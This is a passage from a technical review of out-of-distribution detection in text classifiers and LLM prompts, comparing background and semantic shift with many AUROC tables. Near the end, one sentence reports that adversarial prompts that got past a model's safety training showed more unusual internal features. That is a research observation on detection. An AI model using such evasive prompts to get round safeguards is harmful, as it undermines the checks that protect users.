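| ELECTRA | Background | 59.4 | 43.0 | 39.3 |

BLOOD ranks last on semantic shift and first on background shift. The group concludes that BLOOD detects background shift more effectively, but its AUROC hardly changes between the two, and with ELECTRA it is lower on background shift. The ranking reverses mainly because the other detectors do worse on background shift. BLOOD's lead is also modest in absolute terms. On the same pair of datasets, Baran's group reported 75.7 per cent for MSP and 87.8 for nearest neighbours, although differences between the laboratories make direct comparison with BLOOD's figures unsafe.

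Some disagreements are only about terms. Uppaal and colleagues report that pretrained embeddings detect what they call semantic shift almost perfectly, whereas Chen and colleagues report that such embeddings detect semantic shift poorly. Uppaal's group trained on newsgroup posts and used OOD texts from seven other datasets, including film reviews, inference pairs and requests to a digital assistant. The nearest-neighbour score on pretrained embeddings reached at least 98.8 per cent on all seven. Arora's group would exclude most of these dataset pairs as task shift, and Chen's group would put them in a separate "cross-task" category.

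The two groups' results agree much better when they test the same kind of shift. On unseen classes from News Category, the pretrained Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 55.0 per cent in one experiment and 57.5 in the other. Fine-tuning still helped some detectors more than others. In the experiments by Uppaal and colleagues, it raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by about 33 points but that of the nearest-neighbour score by only 11, from 81.6 to 92.5.

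### What the two categories measured

The datasets that Chen and colleagues used for background shift differ greatly in length, while those for semantic shift hardly differ at all:

| Datasets | Shift | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDB | Background | 19 and 230 |
| Twitter and Jigsaw | Background | 17 and 68 |
| AGNews, known and unseen classes | Semantic | 23 and 21 |
| News Category, known and unseen classes | Semantic | 30 and 29 |
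| ROSTD, known and unknown requests | Semantic | 7 and 7 |
| CLINC150, known and unknown requests | Semantic | 8 and 9 |

A program that only counted tokens would probably separate SST-2 from IMDB almost perfectly but be nearly useless on the semantic pairs. It would appear to detect background shift very well, even though it could not tell a short film review from a short restaurant review.

Embeddings can record text length, although none of the detectors in the comparison simply counts tokens. The near-perfect result for pretrained embeddings on SST-2 and IMDB may therefore depend partly on length, and fine-tuning may hurt detection partly by removing information about length. The MNLI genre pairs are a better test of other kinds of background because they all come from one dataset. PPL still beat MSP on those pairs, but with an average AUROC of 80.2 per cent instead of 87.9.

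Semantic shift varies just as much in difficulty. The next table lists tests of both kinds in order of MSP's AUROC, together with the best result in the same experiment:

| ID and OOD data | Shift | MSP | Best detector | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, known and unknown requests | Semantic | 95.7 | 97.6 | Chen and colleagues |
| Computing and politics newsgroups | Semantic | 91.5 | 98.6 | Baran and colleagues |
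| IMDB and SST-2 | Background | 85.3 | 97.8 | Baran and colleagues |
| HuffPost news, known and unseen classes | Semantic | 74.2 | 80.1 | Baran and colleagues |
| Even- and odd-numbered newsgroups | Semantic | 69.5 | 72.0 | Jelenić and colleagues |
| AGNews, known and unseen classes | Semantic | 64.8 | 75.9 | Chen and colleagues |
| SST-2 and Yelp | Background | 54.3 | 62.7 | Jelenić and colleagues |
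| Tweets and Wikipedia comments | Background | 48.8 | 92.8 | Chen and colleagues |
| Slate and government texts | Background | 45.3 | 61.3 | Arora and colleagues |

Background shift and semantic shift overlap. With suitable detectors, a shift from IMDB to SST-2 is easier to detect than unseen classes of HuffPost news, even though the same sentiment labels still apply to SST-2 and none of the known labels fit the unseen classes.

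The newsgroup results are especially informative because they come from one collection. MSP reached 91.5 per cent when the known classes were about computing and the unseen ones about politics, but only 69.5 per cent when the known classes were the even-numbered groups and the unseen ones the odd-numbered groups. If the groups are in alphabetical order, as is usual, the second split separates PC hardware from Macintosh hardware and baseball from hockey, so the unseen classes share much of their vocabulary with the known ones.

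Length may contribute to the easier result, since politics posts average 407 words and computing posts 219. But it can't be the main reason, because sports posts average 224 words and the same classifier's MSP detected them with an AUROC of 89.8 per cent.

Wang and colleagues propose controlling this difficulty. In their tests on linked texts, they withhold between 10 and 40 per cent of the classes from training. They either choose these classes at random or ask the language model Claude to read the class names and descriptions and pick ones that are similar or dissimilar to the known classes. They expect machine learning to be harder to distinguish from computing theory than from music. All three methods produce semantic shift under the label-set definition, so reporting their results separately keeps a detector from looking good only because the unseen classes were easy to detect. However,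 Claude's judgement of similarity may not match the similarity of the texts themselves.

Some changes fit neither category well. Baran and colleagues replaced each HuffPost text with the same number of random words from other texts in its news category. The result is nonsense, but a topic label such as "sport" could still describe the words. MSP separated the scrambled texts from the originals with an AUROC of 59.0 per cent, and nearest neighbours with 67.6 per cent. Both methods were better at detecting genuine news from unseen classes, at 74.2 and 80.1 per cent, so a text that no longer makes sense can be harder to detect than an unfamiliar topic.

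### Larger and newer models

Larger models do not simply make every detector better. In the experiments by Arora and colleagues, a RoBERTa classifier three times the size improved MSP on background shift. But Chen and colleagues found that the larger RoBERTa made the pretrained Mahalanobis score worse at detecting it:

| Model | Background, pretrained | Background, fine-tuned | Semantic, pretrained | Semantic, fine-tuned |
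|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 110 million parameters | 60.6 | 85.1 | 75.0 | 33.1 |
| RoBERTa, 110 million | 29.9 | 81.0 | 70.7 | 33.9 |
| RoBERTa, 355 million | 58.7 | 83.3 | 83.6 | 34.6 |

These figures are FAR95, so lower is better. In all three models, fine-tuning worsens the detection of background shift and improves the detection of semantic shift. For background shift, FAR95 rises by about 51 points in the smaller RoBERTa but only 24 or 25 in the other two, because their pretrained embeddings were already much less effective.

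The weak results for density-based detection on semantic shift may also be specific to GPT-2 and PPL. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, PPL had an AUROC of 50.5 per cent on CLINC150's unknown requests, about the same as guessing. Zhang and colleagues' likelihood ratio, based on the much larger Llama-2, reached 91.5 per cent. The score and the model both differed, so model size alone may not explain the improvement. Detectors that used the intent labels still did better, but their lead was about 7 points in the later experiment, compared with 47 in the earlier one.

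## Whether a background shift should be flagged at all

Most of the background-shift experiments so far reward a detector for flagging shifted texts even when the classifier would label nearly all of them correctly. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should do this. Some want it to flag any departure from the training data. Others want it to flag only texts from unseen classes, or only texts that the classifier is likely to get wrong. For the film-review classifier, the three policies compare as follows:

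| Text | Flag any departure | Flag unseen classes | Flag mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Book review, labelled correctly | Flag | Accept | Accept |
| Book review, labelled wrongly | Flag | Accept | Flag |
| Ordinary film review, labelled wrongly | Accept | Accept | Flag |

The last column describes an ideal detector, since a real one can only estimate whether a label is wrong.

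### Flagging any departure from the training data

The usual argument for flagging all unfamiliar text is caution. Developers can also respond with domain adaptation, which trains a model to work well in the new domain. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues point out that adaptation usually requires text from that domain, whereas a detector has to guard against shifts for which nobody has collected examples. They therefore think detection can matter more in safety-critical fields such as healthcare, where errors can have serious consequences. Their example is a medical chatbot that fails to recognise a new variant of a disease or a rare combination of illnesses and gives harmful advice. Both cases are closer to unseen classes than to a change of domain or style, so they don't support flagging background shift in particular.

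Duan, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BARLE*, argue that background shift may be more common in practice than semantic shift. They cite Arora's group as saying that semantic shift is rare, but Arora's group said that task shift is rare and described semantic shifts as "commonly occurring". The claim that background shift is more common therefore has little support.

Duan and colleagues also give the example of a manufacturer that uses a sentiment classifier to find out what customers think of its products. They want a detector to flag reviews about delivery or customer service as background shift, because including them could mislead the company. Yet the classifier may label these reviews correctly, since "It arrived three weeks late" is a complaint even if it isn't about the product. The problem is that the company's two labels don't show what an opinion is about. Adding a class for delivery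 and service would solve this, so the example is a better argument for revising the labels than for flagging every new domain.

To train a detector for background shift, Duan's group creates artificial out-of-distribution (OOD) texts. A masked language model, which predicts missing words from the words around them, replaces randomly chosen words in a training text until it has changed a set proportion. For example, "a sane and breathtakingly creative film" becomes "a massive and perfectly executed painting". The classifier then learns from a sum of three losses:

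$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\alpha L_S+\beta L_B$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss. $L_S$ is a margin loss like the one Zhou and colleagues used, which groups embeddings by label, and $L_B$ is a similar loss that separates real texts from altered ones. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the last two.

The replacements are meant to change the background and keep the sentiment, but the words to replace are chosen at random, so sentiment words can be replaced too. In one of the paper's examples, "this disappointed by a movie in a long time" becomes "this follows by a break in a limited budget". The altered text keeps its negative label, although it no longer contains a complaint. Duan and colleagues report that their method detects background shift better without making the classifier less accurate on in-distribution (ID) texts. But $L_B$ trains the model to separate praise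 for a painting from praise for a film, which is wrong if the developer wants to accept both.

Flagging background shift can also treat groups of people unequally. In CivilComments, the background includes mentions of groups such as women or Muslims. Arora and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a BERT classifier's accuracy on the group it handled worst was 34.2 per cent below its average. They suggest that a detector could recognise comments about such groups so that the system handles them differently, but warn that someone could also use it to discriminate. Even if nobody misused it, the detector would hold back more of the comments that mention these groups, including many that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

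### Errors avoided and correct answers lost

Arora and colleagues report accuracy figures that can be used to test the argument from caution. Their sentiment classifier, trained on film reviews from SST-2, was right on 93.8 per cent of new SST-2 reviews and 94.4 per cent of Yelp's business reviews. Their inference classifier, trained on SNLI, was right on 90.1 per cent of new SNLI pairs but only 77.9 per cent of MNLI pairs. The perplexity score (PPL) detected both shifts with an AUROC above 96 per cent.

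If a perfect detector flags 1,000 shifted Yelp reviews, the system avoids 56 errors but loses 944 correct answers. With 1,000 shifted MNLI pairs, it avoids 221 errors but loses 779 correct answers.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error, $C$, and the cost of sending a text to a human reviewer, $R$. Assume that a correct label costs nothing and that the reviewer is always right. If the classifier gets a share $e$ of a group of texts wrong, accepting a text from that group costs $eC$ on average, and rejecting it costs $R$. Rejecting the whole group is cheaper when

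$$\frac{C}{R}>\frac{1}{e}$$

The last two columns below give this break-even ratio for the shifted texts and for new texts from the training domain:

| Training data | Shifted data | Errors avoided per 1,000 | Correct answers lost per 1,000 | Break-even, shifted | Break-even, familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Yelp | 56 | 944 | 17.9 | 16.1 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 111 | 889 | 9.0 | 55.6 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 221 | 779 | 4.5 | 10.1 |
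| MNLI | SNLI | 196 | 804 | 5.1 | 6.6 |

For the classifier trained on SST-2, no cost of error justifies rejecting all the Yelp reviews while accepting all the film reviews. If an error costs more than 17.9 times as much as a human check, a person should check the film reviews too. For the classifier trained on Yelp, rejecting only the film reviews makes sense when an error costs between 9 and about 56 times as much as a human check. PPL's AUROC doesn't reflect this difference, since it is almost the same in both directions (98.7 and 98.9 per cent).

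The error rate fell on three of the group's 12 background shifts, but the average across all 12 rose from 10.4 per cent on familiar texts to 15.4 per cent on shifted ones. If these pairs are typical, a developer who knows only that the background has changed should reject the shifted texts and accept the familiar ones when an error costs between 6.5 and 9.6 times as much as a review. This range is narrow, and a developer can often do better by measuring $e$ directly. A hundred labelled texts from the new domain would usually be enough to distinguish an error rate of 6 per cent from one of 22 per cent.

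Although Arora and colleagues argue for caution, they draw a similar conclusion from their accuracy figures. They suggest that domain adaptation may be a better response than detection when the shift is mainly in background.

### Accepting known classes in new forms

Lang and colleagues limit detection mainly to unseen classes. They treat changes of domain and style as a matter of robustness, so the classifier should learn to handle them. Their formal goal is to find the function $f$ with the lowest expected rate of error:

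$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{I}(y\neq f(x))\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the prediction differs from the true label $y$, and 0 otherwise. All unseen classes share the label $K+1$, so flagging a text means predicting $K+1$. If a book review's true label is positive, flagging the review is an error.

This measure counts every flag on a text from a known class as an error, so flagging such a text never helps, even if the classifier would have given it the wrong label. Flagging all 1,000 MNLI pairs would raise the number of errors from 221 to 1,000. The measure therefore leaves out the main reason for having a reviewer.

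Not flagging background shift makes more sense if developers use flagged texts to extend the system. Lang and colleagues expect future systems to keep learning from unfamiliar inputs, with annotators labelling some of the flagged texts. Annotators looking for new classes would waste time on book reviews that the existing labels already cover.

Some image researchers test whether a detector flags unseen classes but tolerates covariate shift, where known classes appear in new forms. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call such tests "full-spectrum". They object that earlier tests either left out these shifted images or treated them as OOD, although a classifier should be able to generalise to them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) follows the same rule and gives the example of a blurry photograph of a dog, which a classifier should still recognise. *Diffusion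 based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) also counts corrupted images and images in other styles as ID when their classes are known.

Counting background-shifted texts as ID can greatly change a detector's AUROC. Suppose a density detector's scores for each kind of text are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for film reviews, −2 for plot summaries and −3 for restaurant reviews. Plot summaries contain no opinion, so they are an unseen class for a sentiment classifier. If only film reviews count as ID, the AUROC for detecting plot summaries is 92 per cent. If half of the ID texts are restaurant reviews, it falls to 58 per cent, because a restaurant review scores lower than a plot summary 76 per cent of the time.

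PPL's high AUROC on Yelp reviews becomes a fault for the same reason. AUROC alone doesn't determine how many texts a detector flags at a given threshold, but we can estimate this by assuming that both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread. An AUROC of 98.7 per cent then places the averages 3.15 standard deviations apart. A threshold that accepts 95 per cent of film reviews would flag about 93 per cent of Yelp reviews, and under this policy all of those flags are false alarms. On the same assumption, PPL would flag about 83 per cent of the MNLI pairs sent to the SNLI classifier. Maximum softmax probability (MSP), with an AUROC of only 57.5 per cent on the Yelp reviews, would flag about 8 per cent of them. The ideal AUROC for a pure background shift under this policy is 50 per cent, which means that the detector rates the new texts as no more unusual than the old ones.

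Yang and colleagues propose a score, SEM, that should ignore style. It combines one measure based on features that contain both content and style with another based on simple image statistics that capture only style, so that the style cancels. Expressed as a likelihood ratio like that of Ren and colleagues, the idea is

$$\log p(\text{content},\text{style})-\log p(\text{style})=\log p(\text{content}\mid\text{style})$$

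The group reports that SEM significantly outperformed earlier methods on three image benchmarks.

This kind of ratio would work less well on text where style and label are correlated, because it removes the effect of how common a style is but not the effect of an unusual combination of style and content. In the earlier newspaper example, politics accounts for 80 per cent of broadsheet stories but only 20 per cent of tabloid ones. An unmistakably political story would therefore score 1.39 lower in tabloid style than in broadsheet style, although the topic is familiar in both.

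### Flagging likely mistakes

A developer who mainly wants to avoid wrong labels can ignore the type of shift and flag any input the classifier is likely to get wrong. Lang and colleagues describe a closely related task, selective prediction, in which a system abstains when it is uncertain. Researchers have used OOD detectors for this in question answering and inference. Arora and colleagues cite Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) as evidence that training on OOD examples can help in question answering.

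The cost rule for groups also works for single texts if the classifier's probabilities are reliable. The chance that its label for a text is wrong is then $1-S_{\text{MSP}}(x)$, so the system should send the text to a reviewer when

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x)<1-\frac{R}{C}$$

If an error costs ten times as much as a manual check, the threshold for the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.9. A book review with an MSP of 0.95 gets its label automatically, and a film review with an MSP of 0.8 goes to a person for checking. The threshold depends on these costs, rather than on accepting a fixed share of familiar texts, such as 95 per cent.

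By this standard, MSP's poor results on background shift partly reflect good behaviour. Arora and colleagues explain that MSP is close to chance where the classifier generalises well, because a well-calibrated classifier is also confident about its correct answers in the new domain. Their 12 background pairs support this explanation, since MSP tended to be better at detecting the shifts that harmed the classifier more. The correlation between a detector's AUROC and the fall in accuracy is about 0.75 for MSP and 0.29 for PPL. The evidence is limited because the 12 pairs come from only six datasets.

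A model's confidence is an unreliable guide to mistakes caused by spurious features, as on HANS, and calibration measured on familiar texts may not hold in a new domain. It is safer to use a density or distance detector to find a group of unfamiliar texts, then label a sample to estimate the error rate for that group. The detector doesn't have to distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, because the labelled sample can be used to do that.

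Defining out-of-distribution (OOD) text by a model's mistakes makes it harder to build a test set, because the same text can be OOD for one classifier and in-distribution for the next version. The definition also includes ordinary hard cases, such as sarcastic film reviews, which are of little use to annotators looking for new classes. But it is the best definition for deciding whether to issue a label automatically, because an error on a sarcastic film review then matters as much as one on a book review.

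### Finding a new class while the known ones change

A system that flags only unseen classes has to find them even when the known classes are also changing. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria study this problem in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, where "background shift" means any change in the distribution of the known classes. Their method, CoLOR, uses labelled training texts and a batch of unlabelled texts collected after deployment, so it can't judge the first unfamiliar text before others have been collected.

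The guarantee for CoLOR depends on two assumptions. First, some classifier of the chosen kind can separate the new class from the known ones without error. Second, any text from a known class that arrives after deployment is of a kind that could have occurred in the training data. The second assumption allows negative reviews to become more common, but it rules out a move from film reviews to book reviews if the training distribution contained no book reviews. Many of the background shifts in text experiments violate this second assumption.

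Chaudhari and colleagues prove that a weaker condition, which is enough when only the proportions of the known classes change, is not enough here. Their proof uses two situations that produce identical data. Suppose styles A and B are both rare in the training texts, but each makes up half of the texts after deployment. In one situation, A has become more common among the known classes, and B now comes from a new class that looks the same as the old B texts. In the other, A and B are swapped. Any method that is right in one situation is wrong in the other, so no method can guarantee better results than chance. Requiring the new class to look different from all the training texts excludes both situations.

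A simple approach is to train a classifier to distinguish training texts from new ones and flag whatever looks new, but a change in the known classes can mislead it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training reviews are negative. A batch of 1,000 new reviews contains 840 from known product categories, 756 of them negative, and 160 from a new category, half of them negative. Two possible rules give these results:

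| Rule | Training reviews flagged | New reviews missed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag negative reviews | 100 | 164 | 264 |
| Flag the new category | 0 | 840 | 840 |

The simple approach selects the first rule because it separates the two sets of reviews better, but that rule flags 756 reviews from known categories. CoLOR searches for the rule that flags the most new texts while flagging no more than 1 per cent of the training texts. This limit excludes the first rule, which flags 10 per cent of the training texts, but allows the second. The limit would not help if fewer than 1 per cent of the training reviews were negative, even though the second assumption would still hold.

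The developers don't know how large the new class is, so CoLOR trains several detectors at once, each set to flag a different share of the new texts, from 2 to 45 per cent. It keeps the detector that flags the most held-out new texts while staying within the 1 per cent limit. The detectors share their internal representation with the classifier for the known classes.

The group tested CoLOR on Amazon reviews, with product category as the label and sentiment as the background. They used six categories, including software, digital music and musical instruments, and used each in turn as the new class. They discarded three-star reviews, changed the mix of positive and negative reviews in the known categories, and repeated the test with five random splits for each new class. All methods used RoBERTa embeddings, with only the final two layers trained.

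The table gives average results in per cent. AUPRC summarises the share of flagged reviews that belong to the new class at different thresholds. A random detector would score about 16 per cent, the average share of reviews in the new class. OSCR combines classification of the known classes with detection of the new one. ARPL uses only the training data, while uPU also learns from unlabelled new texts.

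| Method | AUROC | AUPRC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLOR | 79 | 54 | 56 |
| uPU | 76 | 51 | 54 |
| Training texts against new texts | 72 | 43 | 50 |
| ARPL | 70 | 27 | 56 |

CoLOR had the highest AUROC in 16 of the 30 runs and the highest AUPRC in 21, but its lead over uPU averaged only three points on each measure. On OSCR it did no better than ARPL. It had a lower AUROC than some other methods on two of the six new classes. With industrial and scientific products as the new class, its AUROC was 68 per cent, compared with 74 for a distance-based method.

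The gain was larger on photographs of indoor scenes, with outdoor scenes as the new class. The background shift lowered the simple approach's AUROC from 100 to 91 per cent, while CoLOR still reached 98 per cent. CoLOR's advantage was clearest when the new class made up less than a fifth of the new images, and the gap to other methods closed quickly once the share passed 30 per cent.

The first assumption may explain part of the difference between text and images. To check it, Chaudhari and colleagues trained a separate classifier with labels for both the new and the known classes, and treated an AUROC and AUPRC above 98 per cent as sufficient separation. The Amazon reviews did not meet this standard. The group takes CoLOR's lead on these reviews as a sign that the method tolerates some overlap, but a three-point lead is modest evidence for this.

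## Applying the distinction to prompts for large language models

The definitions so far depend on a set of labels or on a known collection of training texts. A large language model (LLM) that answers users' prompts has no fixed set of labels, and its developers might not disclose what they trained it on.

### What the definitions lack

The label-set definition doesn't apply, because an LLM responds with free text and there is no list of classes for a prompt to fall outside. The feature definition needs several texts with each label, but if the correct answer is treated as the label, almost every prompt has its own label, so there are no frequencies to compare.

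The reference-model definition requires both a specialised model and a general one. An LLM trained on much of the public web is already the general model, so the fine-tuned likelihood ratio cannot be computed until someone fine-tunes a copy of the LLM on a narrower collection of texts.

"In-distribution" also has several possible meanings. Developers usually pretrain an LLM on a vast corpus, then train it on example prompts with good responses, a stage known as instruction tuning. A question in slang could be common in the corpus but rare among the instruction-tuning prompts. If the developers keep the corpus secret, nobody else can check whether a prompt resembles the text in it.

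### One tax question, changed in two ways

Suppose a company runs an assistant for questions about Irish income tax, and a user asks, "Can I claim tax relief for working from home in Ireland?" A second user asks the same thing in slang: "yo can i get any tax back for wfh in ireland or nah". A third uses the first user's wording but replaces "Ireland" with "Portugal".

To classify these changes, we need a function $g$ that assigns something to each prompt in place of a label. A change from $x$ to $x'$ is then a background change if $g(x)=g(x')$ and a semantic change if not. Three candidates for $g$ are the task the user requests, the correct answer, and whether the prompt falls within the subject area the deployer permits. (The deployer is whoever offers the model to users, here the company.)

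| What replaces the label | Reworded in slang | Asking about Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Requested task | Background: still a question about tax relief | Background: still a question about tax relief |
| Correct answer | Background, if the slang is clear | Semantic, unless both countries' rules give the same answer |
| Permitted area: Irish tax | Background: still permitted | Semantic: no longer permitted |
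| Permitted area: tax in any EU country | Background: still permitted | Background: still permitted |

A user who asks for a French translation of a question instead of an answer is requesting a different task. But whether the task has changed depends on how finely we divide tasks, since "explain Irish tax law" and "explain Portuguese tax law" could count as two tasks.

Slang can change meaning. Tamang and colleagues cite a word that first expresses a negative opinion and later becomes slang for something positive. In the tax example, "is my desk a write-off?" could mean "is it tax-deductible?" or "is it beyond repair?" An amendment to the tax law would be concept shift. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification dataset, distinguishes concept shift from semantic shift.

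The Portuguese question shares ten of its eleven words with the original, while the slang version shares only six of its thirteen. A measure based on shared words would therefore rate the slang as the larger change, even though the slang does not change the answer. To show that a measure can distinguish changes in meaning from changes in form, researchers would have to test it on each kind of change while holding the other roughly constant.

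### Unfamiliar inputs and unfamiliar outputs

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) had already moved from models that predict labels to models that generate text. A conditional language model produces an output text from an input text, as in summarisation or translation. Either text can be unfamiliar, so the group scored the input and output separately.

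They averaged the model's internal representations of the input's tokens to get an embedding $z$, and did the same for the output. The score adapts the idea of a likelihood ratio to distances:

$$\text{RMD}(z)=\text{MD}_{\text{in}}(z)-\text{MD}_{0}(z)$$

$\text{MD}_{\text{in}}$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the training examples, and $\text{MD}_0$ is the distance from a broad collection of web text. If an article's distances are 40 and 60, its score is 40 − 60 = −20, which marks it as familiar. For the output score, the broad collection is what the model generates from web text.

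The summarisation model was trained on BBC news articles, and the translation model on a standard set of English and French sentences. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for some of the OOD datasets. Perplexity is computed on the model's own output.

| Task | OOD data | Output perplexity | Input RMD | Output RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | CNN and Daily Mail news | 42.4 | 82.8 | 95.8 |
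| Summarisation | Casual chats | 85.1 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Translation | Koran | 65.7 | 95.7 | 93.9 |
| Translation | Law | 39.2 | 38.9 | 35.5 |

News from other publishers is mainly a background shift for a summariser, and the output score detected it better than the input score did. One reason may be that the model often responded to fairly ordinary news with text that was nothing like a summary, such as "All images are copyrighted" for a CNN article.

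None of the methods detected the legal texts. These texts shared 48.8 per cent of their distinct words with the training data, the highest share for any test set, and the researchers suggest that this surface similarity hid the change of subject. Missing the legal texts did little harm because the model translated them well.

Scoring input and output separately could help distinguish the two tax questions. Slang should make the input unfamiliar but leave the answer ordinary. If the assistant applied Irish rules to Portugal, however, both the question and the wrong answer would look familiar. Ren's group did not test matched changes of this kind, and on most of their datasets the two scores gave similar results.

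They also used the scores for what they call selective generation, in which the system withholds outputs it predicts will be poor. Perplexity predicted quality less well on unfamiliar inputs. Its rank correlation with human ratings of summaries fell from 0.256 on BBC articles to 0.068 on chats (1 would mean complete agreement). Across all the rated datasets, the correlation was 0.300 for perplexity alone and 0.415 for perplexity combined with the output score.

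Later researchers still compared new text with a chosen collection of familiar texts, but they did so for general-purpose LLMs. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses about 40,000 safe prompts as the familiar collection and treats prompts that differ from these as possible threats. This method groups off-topic questions with harmful ones, so a harmless question about Portuguese tax could in theory count as a threat if the safe collection covered only Irish tax. Other work from 2026 measures shift in everyday prompts.

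### Shift between months, users and places

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, define familiar prompts as those used for instruction tuning. Their framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of a million real queries to OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They divided the English prompts by date, type of user and location, then paired these subsets to create 192 settings, in each of which a model is trained on one subset and tested on another.

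LENS compares the two sets of prompts with four main measures:

- *MAUVE* compares how the two sets are distributed among clusters of embeddings. A value near 1 means that they are alike.
- *Δ-score* estimates from embeddings how well the new prompts represent the old ones. A value of 0.5 means no shift.
- *Perplexity* measures how poorly the fine-tuned model predicts the new prompts.
- *BLEU* measures how many short word sequences the two sets have in common.

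To measure the effect on performance, the researchers fine-tuned three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 training sets, making 81 models. They compared each model's responses with those of an "oracle" that had learned from the same subset as the test prompts. GPT-4o judged which response was better. The table averages the results over the three base models:

| Difference between subsets | Settings | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle |
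|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Random samples of WildChat had an average MAUVE of 0.96, and all three comparisons scored lower, so prompts shifted in each. Both the shift and the losses grew with the gap in time. But across the three rows, the size of the shift does not predict the losses. User groups differed least by MAUVE, yet models tested on another user group lost almost as often as those tested on another location, where MAUVE was close to zero.

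The design may explain part of this pattern. In the time settings, the oracle's training data covered every month up to the test month, including the months used to train the other model. The oracles for user groups and locations had no such overlap with the models they were compared with, so each pair was more likely to differ. The loss rate counts how often GPT-4o preferred the oracle, however small the difference in quality, so an average loss rate of 73 per cent does not mean that the models became 73 per cent worse.

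Perplexity stayed close to its value for random samples. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that pretraining had already made most kinds of prompt predictable, which would make it hard to recognise unfamiliar text with a general model.

None of the four measures separates meaning from form. BLEU responds to wording, and the embedding measures can respond to topic, style or language. The researchers also read 90 pairs of prompts and found several kinds of change together. Later prompts were longer and gave more formatting instructions, heavy users often reused templates, and prompts from different places differed in culture and language. One of their examples from Paris is in French, even though they restricted the data to English, so language may account for some of the shift between locations.

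### Typos and the features inside a model

Almost any text might occur in an LLM's pretraining corpus, so Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) began *At the Edge of Understanding* with a small model whose training data they controlled. They trained it from scratch on TinyStories, whose simple stories, written by GPT-4, should contain almost no typos. They then added typos to a chosen share of the words in each test story by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one nearby on the keyboard, or changing the capitalisation.

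The group examined how the model processed these stories using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes for each token) with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many such features correspond to recognisable concepts. When every word had a typo, nearly 30 per cent more features became active than in the clean stories.

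Their "energy score", which is unrelated to the score computed from a classifier's logits, measures how hard an activation $h$ is to describe with the usual features:

$$F(h)=\frac{\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2}{s}+\sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The first term is the error in the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat h$, divided by the median error $s$ on training data. In the second term, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $p_i$ is how often it was active in training. A feature that was active 1 per cent of the time adds 4.6 per unit of strength, while one active half the time adds nothing.

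This score detected stories with typos in a fifth of their words at an AUROC of 81.5 per cent, compared with 76.2 per cent for the Mahalanobis distance. The typos change a story's form but leave its meaning largely intact, so the test shows that the score responds to form. The group did not test the opposite case, a new meaning in familiar wording.

Modern poetry and Shakespeare also served as examples of unfamiliar style, but they differ from children's stories in subject too. The average score was 527.9 for clean stories, 558.0 for modern poems, 568.7 for stories with typos in half of their words, and 600.4 for Shakespeare. The misspelled stories therefore appeared more unusual than the modern poems, but we can't tell why from the score alone.

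A change in form can lower a model's accuracy even if the correct answer stays the same. The group added typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, but left the numbers unchanged. With typos in 5 per cent of words, accuracy fell from 66.7 to 51.0 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91.3 to 86.5 per cent for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from 2025.

Memorisation of test questions may explain some of this fall. On a version of the test designed to exclude questions found in training data, Llama lost 7.4 points with typos in 75 per cent of words, less than half of what it lost on the original test with typos in 5 per cent.

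In another experiment, the group fine-tuned Llama to process error-containing speech-recognition transcripts more like the clean original passages. Accuracy on questions about the transcripts rose by 8.9 points, but it also rose by 7.9 points on the clean passages, so most of the gain probably came from something other than correcting for form.

The same researchers found more unusual features in adversarial prompts that got past a model's safety training than in those that failed. Such prompts can combine a familiar request with an odd framing, so this result does not separate meaning from form either.

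### Restricting an assistant to its subject

A deployer's permitted area comes closest to a conventional label, because the deployer can collect examples of permitted requests. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) uses only such examples to decide whether a request is in scope. It also uses sparse autoencoders, but examines how the active features change from one model layer to the next.

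Their method first discards features that are common in all kinds of text, much as Ren's group had earlier suggested treating stop words as background. It then keeps the ten strongest features at each layer and counts how often one feature follows another in permitted texts. For example, a feature for company takeovers might often precede one for financial reports. A request gets a high anomaly score if its features follow each other in unusual ways.

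Shaheen and Mendelson compared this method with the fine-tuned likelihood ratio. The table gives AUROCs in per cent for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2:

| Permitted and excluded texts | What differs | Feature transitions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts; IMDB reviews | Form and meaning | 91.7 | 99.8 |
| One AGNews topic; the other three | Mainly meaning | 92.0 | 76.5 |
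| SNIPS, known and unknown requests | Mainly meaning | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| ROSTD, known and unknown requests | Mainly meaning | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| CLINC150, known and unknown requests | Mainly meaning | 73.9 | 86.6 |

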